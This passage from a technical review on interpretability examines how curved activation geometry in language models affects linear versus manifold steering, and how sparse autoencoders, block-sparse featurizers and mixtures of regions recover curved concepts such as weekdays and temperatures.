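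Energy also doesn't measure whether steering worked. A path that never left Monday would have an energy of 0. So would a path that stayed at Monday for 25 steps and at Thursday for the next 25, although the researchers object to exactly this kind of jump. Blends of distant answers raise the energy. An even split between Monday and Thursday has an overlap of 0.71 with certainty about Monday, which gives an energy of 0.35, so three such steps would more than account for the whole 0.93. The plots, which show the order of the answers, are stronger evidence against linear steering of weekdays than the energy is.

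Manifold steering moves through the days in the right order partly because of how the curve is fitted. The curve passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday has to visit both. Straight segments connecting the average activations for the four days in order would visit them too. The paper does not compare these two paths, which would show how much the smooth curve adds beyond passing through the right points in the right order.

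The two methods differed in how much of the activation they replaced, as well as in their paths. Linear steering replaced the whole activation at each step, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 leading components and left the rest of the prompt's activation unchanged. A cleaner experiment would change the same components in both cases.

The results extend to two dimensions. For tasks where Llama learns the layout of a grid or cylinder from a random walk in the prompt, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a surface with two coordinates. Moving along one coordinate of the grid changed the row and left the column almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. Linear steering again jumped between distant places. Straight-line distances were less misleading here. Their correlation was 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder, compared with 0.99 in both cases for distances along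 the surface.

### The chord from Monday to Thursday

On an ideal circle of weekdays, cutting straight across the circle does not cause the jumps. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday at 51, Wednesday at 103 and Thursday at 154. The midpoint of the chord from Monday to Thursday lies at 77 degrees, exactly between Tuesday and Wednesday. Its direction is therefore right, but its distance from the centre is cos 77° = 0.22, or 22% of the usual length.

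To see what this does to the output, we can give each day an output vector at its own angle, take the dot product of each vector with the activation, and multiply the scores by 10. An activation at Monday gives Monday a probability of 96% and its two neighbours 2% each. The first two columns of the table show the probabilities halfway from Monday to Thursday, along the arc and along the chord.

| Day | Arc of the circle | Chord of the circle | Chord of a curve with extra bends |
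|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.1% | 9% | 49% |
| Tuesday | 50% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Wednesday | 50% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Thursday | 0.1% | 9% | 49% |
| Friday | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Saturday | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Sunday | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The probabilities are flatter on the chord than on the arc, but the days still become most likely in the right order. Monday is the most likely day for the first 36% of the chord, Tuesday until halfway, Wednesday until 64%, and Thursday after that. A short move does even less damage. Halfway along the chord from Monday to Tuesday, the activation keeps 90% of its length.

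The last column adds two more dimensions, in which the days go around a second circle twice as fast, and shrinks everything so that each activation still has length 1. Karkada and colleagues predict such a second wave for the months, where it bends the circle into a saddle. Neighbouring days are still the closest, but days three steps apart are now closer together than days two steps apart. The chord now goes straight from Monday to Thursday, and neither Tuesday nor Wednesday rises above 0.2%. The second circle can be smaller than the first and still have this effect. About a third of the radius is enough if the output vectors bend in the same way.

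The correlations for Llama fit this explanation. On an ideal circle, straight-line distance correlates with distance along the arc at about 0.98. Llama's correlations are lower, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months, so its loops must be uneven or bend through further dimensions, the month loop much more than the weekday loop.

Jumps could also occur without a curve, if each day had its own direction, perpendicular to the other six. A blend of Monday's and Thursday's directions would then contain nothing of Tuesday's or Wednesday's. A jump therefore rules out a single line and a flat circle, but the days could still form either a bent curve or a set of separate directions that happen to have an order.

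The flattening also depends on what else is in the activation. Llama rescales its final activation before scoring the tokens. If the activation contained only the day, rescaling would restore the midpoint to its full length and undo the flattening. A real activation contains much more, so rescaling undoes only part of the flattening.

The short midpoint also seems too close to the centre to represent uncertainty between two days. When Gupta and colleagues gave models sentences that were evenly split between two days, the activation moved only about a quarter of the way towards the centre, whereas a midpoint at 22% of the usual length lies about three quarters of the way in.

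Wurgaft and colleagues also produced uncertainty by asking the larger Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days. The larger the number, the less certain the model was. When they grouped the questions by the size of this number, the averages formed a stack of circles, roughly like a bent cylinder. Steering around one of the first three circles kept the days in order, and the outputs were less certain on each successive circle. An uncertain answer can therefore be a natural output. A curve fitted only to the averages for each answer does not include it, so the energy measure would count it as unnatural.

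### Working backwards from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the car experiment's reverse test on Llama. They chose 20 target outputs along the behaviour manifold between two points, such as Thursday and Sunday. They then took a straight line between the average activations for those two points and adjusted it to bring the model's outputs as close as possible to the targets. If natural outputs require activations on the curve, the adjusted line should bend towards it.

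Unlike the car's "behaviour", these outputs come from the model's own remaining layers, so the result could have turned out differently. The researchers scored each adjusted path with an R² that compares how far its points lie from the fitted curve with how far they spread around their own average. A score of 1 means every point is on the curve. The adjusted paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months and 0.78 for letters, while straight lines scored 0.42, 0.32 and 0.23. For ages, the adjusted paths scored only 0.47, against 0.24 for straight lines.

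The result for ages leaves a lot unexplained. A path from age 36 to 91 passes more than fifty ages, and the low correlation of 0.36 suggests that the curve folds many times. The adjusted path was a smooth curve through ten points that could move in only 32 of the 64 components. Perhaps it was too stiff to follow all the folds, but the researchers did not test whether more points or components would improve the fit. Alternatively, activations away from the curve may be able to produce natural outputs for ages.

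The procedure gives some reason to take this second possibility seriously for the other tasks too. For months, letters and ages, the researchers added a small penalty for activations of unusual length, to stop the search from drifting into what they call a "high-norm shortcut". If such shortcuts exist, activations off the curve can also produce natural outputs. The penalty may also push the search towards the curve by itself. If the curve is a circle around the origin, for example, an activation at the middle of a chord is shorter than those on the circle, and correcting its length moves it onto the arc. The weekday test used no penalty and still reached 0.77, so the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. The score also covers only the dimensions in which the fitted curve extends, so a path could leave the curve in other dimensions without lowering its score.

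For weekdays, the reverse test is good evidence that the model's natural outputs depend on activations near the curve. For ages, it shows only that the straight line is not the best path.

### Moving a mean without widening the spread

Steering can also fail by changing something it was meant to leave alone. To study this, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, drew whole numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and gave Llama 3.2 1B the list as text. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the bell curve. The model had in effect estimated both the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers spread.

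Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100, and the activations formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation with the mean fixed at 500 gave a second curve. When they added the change in activation for a new mean to the change for a new standard deviation, the result did not match the model's actual activations for that combination.

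A set of nine linear probes, one for each mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, identified the correct mean in 87% of cases at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe that separated 300 from 350 did progressively worse on pairs of means further away. Covering the whole curve therefore takes several directions, each suited to one part of it.

Sarfati and colleagues tested steering by taking the difference between the average last-layer activations for means of 300 and 700 and adding half of it to activations for 300. The output's mean moved towards 500 as intended, but its spread became much wider. Moving along the fitted curve changed the mean and kept the spread close to 100. A third method, which followed the gradual change in the probes' directions, also kept the spread, but only for means between 300 and 500. The researchers plot these results but don't quantify the error.

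A straight path did not have to widen the spread. A normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ gives the number x a log-probability of −(x − μ)²/(2σ²), plus a constant. The table applies this formula to three numbers, without the constant.

| Distribution | x = 300 | x = 500 | x = 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 300, standard deviation 100 | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| Mean 700, standard deviation 100 | −8 | −2 | 0 |
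| Average of the two | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Mean 500, standard deviation 100 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The last two rows differ by 2 everywhere, and adding a constant to every score does not change the probabilities. Linear steering at the last layer would therefore give exactly the right answer if the model's scores followed the bell curve exactly and its output layer only took dot products. But if the model scored the most distant number at −5 instead of −8, the average would be −2.5, −2 and −2.5, which is almost flat. Llama's scores for very unlikely numbers may well be imprecise, and this would be enough to explain the wide spread. Sarfati and colleagues attribute the spread to the curvature of the activations and do not separate the two explanations.

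The spread of the model's output also grows without any steering. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the output's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. A wide output is a reasonable response to conflicting evidence. Linear steering failed because it widened the output when the aim was to change only the mean.

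### Where a single direction works

Most practical steering has a simpler aim than moving a model from Monday to Thursday by way of Tuesday. Someone who wants more cheerful answers needs only that result, and there may be no intermediate states the model has to pass through in order.

In such cases, the effect of a straight push can be quite predictable. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow and colleagues, found an S-shaped response to steering. As Wurgaft and colleagues summarise the result, when a concept's geometry fits the linear hypothesis, its log-probability rises linearly with the amount of steering. Because probabilities have to add up to 1, this produces the S shape. Suppose a concept has a probability of 1% and each unit of steering multiplies its odds by ten. The probability then goes from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%.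 Every step follows the same rule, including the large jumps in the middle, so a few measurements would be enough to predict the rest.

A similar rule applies to the last step of any model, if we ignore the final rescaling. Each token's score is a dot product, so adding a fixed vector changes that score by a fixed amount. When researchers add the vector earlier in the network, the layers in between can make this amount vary.

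*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites earlier studies in which truthfulness and sentiment each correspond to a straight direction, and moving the activation along that direction changes how strongly the model expresses the property. Others have reported the same for refusal. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors to monitor and control character traits, which Wurgaft and colleagues list among their examples of linear steering. These are abstract properties of whole answers, and much closer than the day of the week to what developers want to control.

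This evidence supports the claim that moving along a direction changes the concept, but it doesn't show that the concept's activations lie on a line. A researcher who compares truthful with untruthful statements has only two average activations, and any two points lie on a line. The researcher could detect a curve only with examples of intermediate degrees of the concept.

### Why some behaviours resist steering

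Even where steering works on average, it can fail for many individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines this in Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For each set, the thesis computes a steering vector by averaging the difference between the two answers' activations over 250 pairs, then tests it on 500 other questions.

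The steering vectors raised the score of the intended answer on average, but they made that answer less likely on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets of questions.

Two properties of the activations predicted which behaviours would respond to steering. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual activation differences and the steering vector. The second is how well the activations for the two answers separate along the steering direction, measured as the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread within each group. When agreement was high and separation was clear, steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions.

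When the individual differences point in different directions, they partly cancel out, so their average, the steering vector, is short. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour have the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector is 1 divided by this ratio. That is about 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) for the most steerable and less than 0.25 (more than 75 degrees) for the least steerable. So even for the most steerable behaviours, no single direction comes close to fitting every example.

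A curve would cause this kind of disagreement. On the circle of weekdays, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point in directions 154 degrees apart. A steering vector for "one day later" that averaged all seven steps from each day to the next would have length zero, because the steps cancel. The thesis concludes that a single straight direction cannot closely approximate the representations of behaviours that steer unreliably.

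But disagreement has other possible causes. A set of questions labelled with one behaviour may involve several, each with its own straight direction. The model may also represent the behaviour only weakly, so unrelated differences between the questions dominate. The thesis does not fit any curves, and its author notes that the link between geometry and steering success is only a correlation. Wurgaft and colleagues go further than this evidence allows when they suggest that curved geometry causes the brittleness and side effects of linear steering. Their experiments support this for weekdays, months, letters and ages, but they did not examine the behaviours on which other researchers had found steering unreliable.

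The thesis compares seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one kind was usually hard with the others, which suggests that the difficulty lies in how the model represents the behaviour. The vectors that different prompts produced for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Nearly perpendicular directions can therefore have similar average effects, so a successful steering vector need not be *the* direction of the concept.

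For the less steerable behaviours, the two groups of activations overlapped along the steering vector, but another linear direction separated them completely. This is weak evidence that a probe can succeed where steering fails, because the thesis fitted that direction to the same 1,000 activations on which it measured the separation. Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, enough for a flat boundary to almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels. A fair test would measure the separation on activations not used to fit the direction.

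### Finding a path without labels

To compare the two kinds of steering on behaviours like these, researchers would first need a curve to follow. Wurgaft and colleagues had a label for every question, and for letters and ages they also supplied the order. For weekdays and months, they used the labels to compute average activations, then got the order from each average's angle in the first two principal components.

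Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) remove part of this requirement in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They trained a small network to assign new coordinates to Llama's activations, so that the straight-line distance between two activations in these coordinates matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. Steering then means finding a short path under this learned distance, in which a step is longer the more it changes the output. The method needs a list of the possible answer tokens, such as the seven weekdays, but it doesn't need labels for individual prompts or an order for the answers.

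On the same four tasks in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the learned paths had 12 times less energy than the earlier methods for weekdays and 2.4 times less for months, but more energy for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. At the end of the path, the intended answer was 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable as with the better of the earlier methods.

Oozeer and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because their method replaced the whole activation, while linear steering and steering along the fitted curve replaced only 64 components. They attribute part of their method's stronger effect to this difference. Versions of their method that worked within the 64 components did not have the same advantage. In the earlier experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, linear steering was the method that replaced the whole activation. If replacing everything helps a method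 reach its target, this difference probably favoured linear steering, which still had the higher energy.

Listing answer tokens is easy for weekdays but much harder for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because no fixed set of next words expresses different degrees of it. Wurgaft and colleagues measured only the next token, which named the concept itself in all their tasks. A sycophantic answer spans many sentences, and its first word can also begin an honest answer. To fit a curve for sycophancy, researchers would need a way to grade whole answers and enough intermediate examples to see whether the activations bend between the two extremes.

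## What do sparse autoencoders do with a curved concept?

Researchers have to find a curve before they can steer along it, and for most concepts they have no labels to sort the activations by. Without labels, they usually look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a learned dictionary. The autoencoder can also rebuild activations that lie on a curve, but it may use different directions for different parts of the curve.

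### Why short pieces can cost less than the whole curve

If the encoder gives an activation x the coefficients z, and D is the dictionary, training minimises

‖x − zD‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many directions, with weight λ. R(z) can be the number of non-zero coefficients or their sum. Some versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number k of active directions. In most versions, coefficients can't be negative.

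Suppose a concept lies on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Two perpendicular directions span the circle's plane, but with non-negative coefficients they reach only a quarter of the circle. If the autoencoder also has the two opposite directions, it can rebuild every point exactly, using two of the four directions at once for nearly every point. Alternatively, the autoencoder can learn many directions in the same plane, each of which is active alone on the arc nearest to it.

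| Directions in the plane | Active at once | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.023 |
| 36 | 1 | 0.0025 |

If the loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ for each active direction, it is 2λ for the exact solution and λ + 0.023 for the twelve arcs. The arcs therefore have the lower loss whenever λ is above 0.023, and with 36 arcs this threshold falls to 0.0025. Penalising the sum of the coefficients has a similar effect, since the sum averages 1.27 for the exact solution and 0.99 for the twelve arcs. If only k directions can be active at once, using one for the circle instead of two leaves another to represent something else in the same activation.

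*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for any curved feature. A penalty that counts directions increases with every dimension a feature occupies, so a tight limit on directions favours approximating each neighbourhood of the curve with a single direction. The paper presents this as a consequence of its theory, without a separate proof.

The size of the dictionary limits how finely a sparse autoencoder can divide a circle, because directions used for one circle are not available for other concepts. Surfaces need even more directions. With twelve arcs, no point on the circle is more than 15 degrees from a direction, but covering a sphere that closely takes at least 59 directions.

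### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues, defines these solutions precisely. In the global solution, an autoencoder captures a manifold at precision ε, which means that one small set of directions can rebuild every point on the manifold with an error of at most ε. The set can have no more directions than the number of dimensions the manifold spans.

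In the local solution, called tiling, different directions cover different regions of the manifold. In shattering, one form of tiling, the regions hardly overlap and each point activates only one or a few directions of its own. In dilution, each point activates several directions and shares many of them with neighbouring points, but no small set of directions covers the whole manifold.

The researchers prove that capture is guaranteed under demanding conditions. The dictionary must contain k directions that exactly span the manifold's k dimensions, and no two directions in the dictionary may have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more, ignoring its sign. For a circle, this means any two directions must be more than 70 degrees apart, while the twelve arc directions are spaced only 30 degrees apart. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that can use negative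 coefficients. The theorem therefore shows what kind of dictionary would allow capture, but not whether training produces one.

Bhalla and colleagues tested what training produces, using artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and straight segments. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes, in 128 dimensions. They trained autoencoders with 512 directions and varied the limit on how many could be active at once from 3 to 25. The autoencoders shattered the shapes when the limit was low and diluted them when it was high.

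The autoencoders captured the shapes best when limited to about four active directions. This is puzzling because the shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four shapes at once should take about ten active directions. Perhaps even the best score was far from complete capture.

The researchers then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions and 500 million tokens of text. They analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. For each of nine concepts, including days, years, colours, temperatures and ages, they selected directions one at a time, choosing those that best explained the concept's activations. After each choice, they measured how much of the variance the selected directions explained together.

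The score levelled off only when the set had many more directions than the concept has dimensions. If the autoencoders had captured the concept, the score would have levelled off once the two numbers were equal, so the researchers conclude that these autoencoders dilute the shapes. They write that dilution often involves about ten times as many directions as dimensions. The main result is an average over all the concepts and autoencoders, so it doesn't show how much concepts differ from one another.

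Not every direction was a local piece. For years in dates, some directions fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, while others responded to the decade. Each last-digit direction corresponds to one position on a ten-position dial, like the dials Llama uses for arithmetic.

The autoencoders had separate directions for separate weekdays, which may not be a defect. If the model represents the days as seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues concluded, seven directions describe them well and leave out only their order. The argument that autoencoders fragment a concept is stronger for temperatures and ages, where intermediate values are meaningful.

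### Twenty-three labels and no rhyme

Researchers usually interpret a dictionary using automatic labels, which are short descriptions that a language model writes from texts on which a direction fires. Goodfire gives an example in which these labels miss the concept. Its researchers found a shape in a language model's activations that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", with "door" at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" further along, and "wire" at the other end.

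A sparse autoencoder rebuilds this shape from 23 directions. According to their labels, these directions respond to patterns such as words beginning with "Hor", words beginning with "Port", and the word "Corporate" in headings, but none of the labels refers to rhyme.

Seventeen of the 23 labels describe words or fragments that contain "or", so a reader who saw them side by side might guess the connection. Five have no visible link to "or", such as the labels for boundaries between HTML tags and for the sides of triangles. The labelling procedure may be partly responsible, because it mostly described spelling, which doesn't reliably indicate rhyme. For example, "word" contains "or" but does not rhyme with "door". Goodfire doesn't report any edits along this shape, so we don't know whether the model uses it to choose rhymes.

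Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a milder case. On the curve for temperature, a direction labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end, and another labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the model places the temperatures between these extremes in order.

### Finding the pieces that belong together

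Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover whole curves by grouping the directions of a trained autoencoder that activate together. Engels and colleagues had grouped directions by the angles between them, but that method can miss directions that belong to the same curve. Two directions that capture a circle may be perpendicular, and two that cover opposite sides of it point in opposite directions.

For each activation, they recorded only whether each direction fired (+1) or not (−1). They then fitted an Ising model, which physicists use to describe how the atoms in a magnet influence each other. It assigns every pattern of firing s a probability:

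p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often direction i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if directions i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. It is zero if, once we know which of the remaining directions fire, knowing whether i fires doesn't help us predict whether j does.

This last condition removes indirect links. For example, directions for Monday and invoices might often fire together only because both are common in business emails. A simple count would link them. If the dictionary also has a direction for business emails, the Ising model can explain their co-occurrence through that direction and set the coupling between Monday and invoices to zero.

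Directions that capture a manifold together should have positive couplings, while directions that shatter it should have negative ones because only one fires at a time. Dilution should produce both. The method therefore groups directions with strong couplings of either sign, then checks whether a few principal components describe most of the variation in each group's coefficients. The check is necessary because directions can exclude each other without representing a curve. For example, directions for different dog breeds would exclude each other even if the breeds had no order.

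The researchers compared five ways of measuring the link between two directions, using three directions each for colours, days and temperatures. Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, and so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one direction fires when the other does. Cosine similarity and the correlation between how strongly two directions fire did not separate them clearly. The comparison used only nine directions, so it can't show whether the Ising model is worth the extra computation.

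In a dictionary of 32,768 directions, the full method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. The researchers do not say how many known curves the method missed. They regard the method as a workaround because many directions respond to several things at once, which blurs the pattern of firing.

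### Charging for a block instead of a direction

Fel and colleagues change the training objective to make the autoencoder less likely to split a curve into pieces. Their block-sparse featurizer, a method for splitting activations into features, divides the dictionary into blocks of b directions each. It gives each block g a list of b coefficients, z_g, which may be negative, whereas a sparse autoencoder gives each direction one coefficient. The length of z_g as a vector shows how strongly the concept is present, and the proportions between its entries show which variety of the concept it is.

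The underlying objective is

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

A block with two directions exactly rebuilds every point on the circle from the earlier example and counts only once, so twelve separate arcs no longer have an advantage. In practice, two of the three versions keep only the k blocks with the longest lists, and the third uses a penalty that shrinks every block.

Fel and colleagues derive this objective from a model of how activations arise. They assume that each activation is the sum of contributions from a few concepts, plus random noise, and that each concept's contribution lies in its own small, flat subspace. If the contribution of a concept that is present is equally likely to be anywhere within a ball in that subspace, the most probable explanation of an activation is the one that minimises the objective. They call the model a hypothesis, and it could be wrong for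 a real network.

They tested the method on 128 artificial shapes, half of them straight segments, with four shapes in each data point. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026, Columbia University) reports a similar test. The table shows the average share of a shape's variance that each method recovered. The two teams tuned and scored the ordinary autoencoder differently, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

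| Method | Fel and colleagues | Jerpelea and Ananthram |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Sparse autoencoder with regrouping | not tested | 0.65 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.77 |

Blocks did best in both tests, though Jerpelea and Ananthram's results favoured them less. Regrouping recovered much of the difference when the shapes occurred independently. When some shapes tended to occur together, regrouping's score fell to 0.59, while blocks stayed at 0.77. Concepts in real text often occur together, so regrouping would probably do worse there too. However, the data in both tests had exactly the structure that block-sparse featurizers assume.

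Jerpelea and Ananthram found that blocks can also split a shape, usually into two nearly perpendicular parts. They trained ten featurizers from different random starts. Segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always fitted into one block, while other shapes split in only some runs. Every shape fitted into one block in at least one run, so the design can keep each shape whole, but training doesn't reliably do so. Using exactly as many blocks as shapes did not help, and every shape split when eight blocks could be active instead of four.

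Their remedy makes blocks that cover similar directions compete, so that only the one with the longer list may fire. A block that wins often enough permanently excludes the other. This raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90% on the data where shapes occur together.

### Blocks in vision models

The clearest result on a real network concerns curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each of these neurons responds to curved lines at a narrow range of orientations. Directions from a sparse autoencoder cover most of the orientations the neurons miss, but each direction still covers only a narrow range. Fel and colleagues found a single block that responds to curves at every orientation.

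As a curve rotates through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces waves like those that Karkada and colleagues derived for the months. Waves that complete one, two and three cycles per rotation account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the contribution's variance. To check that these waves were not artefacts, the researchers replaced everything except the first wave with noise of the same strength. The second and third waves then fell to 0.04% each.

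They also trained featurizers on DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images. In pictures of twelve computer-generated objects under a moving sun, the strength of one block followed the amount of light on each object, and a second block followed the shadows. Both blocks responded to all twelve objects, so they represent something about the lighting rather than a particular shape.

To compare featurizers of different sizes, Fel and colleagues measured how many bits each needs to describe an activation. The count covers which blocks are active, their coefficients, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Recording which directions are active takes far fewer bits when they are grouped into blocks. If 30 directions are grouped into 10 blocks of three, there are 45 ways to choose two blocks, compared with 593,775 ways to choose six directions individually. On DINOv3, the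 version with perpendicular directions inside each block gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. Even when blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, the average block effectively used only two to four.

Fel, Kowal and Byun also conclude, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that most concepts in these vision models are multidimensional. This conclusion is less secure than the finding about curve detectors, because a penalty on blocks favors grouping unrelated straight features that often occur together. Two such features take up two blocks if they are separate but only one if they share. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw this happen in their artificial data, where a single block sometimes held as many as three straight features. A block that uses three dimensions may contain one three-dimensional concept or three one-dimensional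 ones. Checking whether its coordinates vary independently, as Engels and colleagues did for weekdays, would help distinguish these cases.

A block also identifies only the flat space that contains a curve, not where the curve lies within it. The midpoint of a straight line between two points on a circle is in the same plane as the circle, so the block allows it just as it allows the points on the circle. Before steering an image generator within its blocks for hats, men and coffee, Fel and colleagues fitted a separate map of where the activations lay inside each block. Moving across the map then changed the images gradually. They show these results as pictures and do not score them.

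### Blocks in language models

Fel and colleagues doubt that their method will carry over directly to language. In text, concepts form hierarchies and depend on what came before, but the method treats each activation separately and each block as independent.

Two informal releases for the language model Qwen3-8B give an early indication. One of them, *bsf_070926*, has 4,096 blocks of 64 dimensions and activates 16 blocks for each token, which gives 1,024 coefficients. It explains 86.5% of the variance. Several of the ordinary autoencoders on Llama explained about 86%, although the models and layers differ, and some of the Llama autoencoders used only 64 or 128 coefficients per token.

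Only 362 of the 4,096 blocks fire to any useful extent, and about eight that are always on carry roughly half of the signal. These always-on blocks are unlikely to correspond to single concepts. The second release, *bsf_071226*, boosts blocks that rarely fire and holds back those that fire too often. It explains 84.8% of the variance with half as many blocks. Neither release tests whether blocks recover a known curve, such as the months.

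Researchers have also begun to try blocks on models that control robots. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares blocks with sparse autoencoders on these models and describes the familiar pattern of many single directions tiling one helix.

### One region at a time

Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, take a different approach. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the method divides activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation. It assumes that an activation arises in two steps:

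1. Choose one region c.
2. Start at its centre μ_c and move along its directions W_c by random amounts z.

Adding noise ε gives x = μ_c + zW_c + ε. For a new activation, the method calculates the probability that each region produced it. Statisticians call this model a mixture of factor analysers.

The regions can follow a curve like a row of short, flat tiles. Each region has its own centre, so it can lie anywhere along the curve, whereas every direction in a sparse autoencoder starts from the same origin.

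A mixture of regions is harder to use when an activation contains several concepts at once. Suppose seven regions are enough for the days of the week and twelve for the months. A text that involves both a day and a month fits neither set, and covering every combination could take 84 regions. A method that adds contributions needs only the original 19 pieces. When the mixture gives two regions equal probability, this means that either one could apply, not that both concepts are present.

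On the artificial shapes, the mixture recovered 0.38 of the variance. The data were constructed as sums, so a method that chooses one region was bound to do badly. When Fel and colleagues kept the directions the mixture had learned but added contributions from several regions, the score rose to 0.88. The mixture had therefore found useful subspaces but combined them in the wrong way for these data. Fel and colleagues don't consider adding the contributions a coherent method, because it abandons the assumption on which the regions were trained.

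Bhalla and colleagues trained a mixture for comparison, and it explained about 55% of the variance on Llama. Both scores come from researchers who were developing or testing other methods, and Shafran's group might have tuned the mixture better.

| | Sparse autoencoder with regrouping | Block-sparse featurizer | Mixture of regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An activation is assumed to be | a sum of a few directions | a sum of points from a few small subspaces | a point in one region |
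| What it recovers | pieces of a curve, and a guess about which belong together | the flat space around a curve | flat patches along a curve |
| Main cost | a second step that concepts occurring together can mislead | a block size chosen in advance, and blocks that split or merge concepts | possibly a region for every combination of concepts |

Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to avoid choosing a block size by mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions. They tested four selection rules, but training did not assign the shapes to blocks of the right size under any of them. Either the large blocks crowded out the small ones, or the small blocks crowded out the large ones.

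### Is a fragmented curve still useful?

Goodfire's researchers do not recommend giving up sparse autoencoders. Bhalla and colleagues argue that an autoencoder with accurate reconstructions must still contain the concept's geometry, spread over many coefficients. In the example with twelve arcs, the direction that fires gives the position on the circle to within 15 degrees.

A comparison between autoencoders supports this. The individual directions differed greatly from one autoencoder to another, but on activations from a single manifold, the coefficients gave similar layouts. This is good evidence that much of the manifold's shape survives. Some detail may still be missing, because the autoencoders leave up to 15% of the overall variance unexplained, and small bends in a curve account for little variance.

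How much the fragmentation matters depends on what the directions are used for. Finding texts about extreme heat takes only the direction that fires on them, but moving a model gradually from cold to hot takes the directions for everything in between, in the right order. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that fragmentation explains why steering with single dictionary directions is often brittle, but they don't test this by steering with a whole group instead.

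Most of the research in this section comes from Goodfire, which is also developing replacements for sparse autoencoders. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both of Goodfire's main papers on the subject and is also an author of the mixture method. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic provide some outside support for the finding that dictionaries tile curves. They found dictionary features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that each cover a range of character counts.

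The proposed remedies have had less outside testing. Jerpelea and Ananthram first tried to regroup the directions of sparse autoencoders in vision models, including with couplings like those of the Ising model, but had little success. They then trained block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and on CLIP, which relates images to text. Removing blocks affected the concepts they belonged to, but most concepts were spread over several blocks, so the researchers had to remove quite a few at once to see the effect.

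## Does a curved concept refute the linear representation hypothesis?

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can treat a curved concept the way a block-sparse featurizer does, as a set of points in a small flat space. A circle lies in a plane, and a linear probe can read a point's position along each of two perpendicular directions in that plane. If the hypothesis allows a concept two directions instead of one, the circles for weekdays and months fit it. Curves are therefore evidence against claim (c), that one direction is the whole representation of a concept, but much weaker evidence against the idea that activations are sums.

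### A circle as two straight features

This defence applies to the star ratings on a half circle. A rating t has the coordinates x₁ = −cos(πt/4) and x₂ = sin(πt/4), so its activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the horizontal and vertical directions. Elhage and colleagues' definition requires only such a sum and allows the strengths, here x₁ and x₂, to be non-linear, so the half circle counts as two linear features that both depend on the rating. More complicated curves need more directions, such as the six that contain most of Claude's curve for character counts, but the same argument applies.

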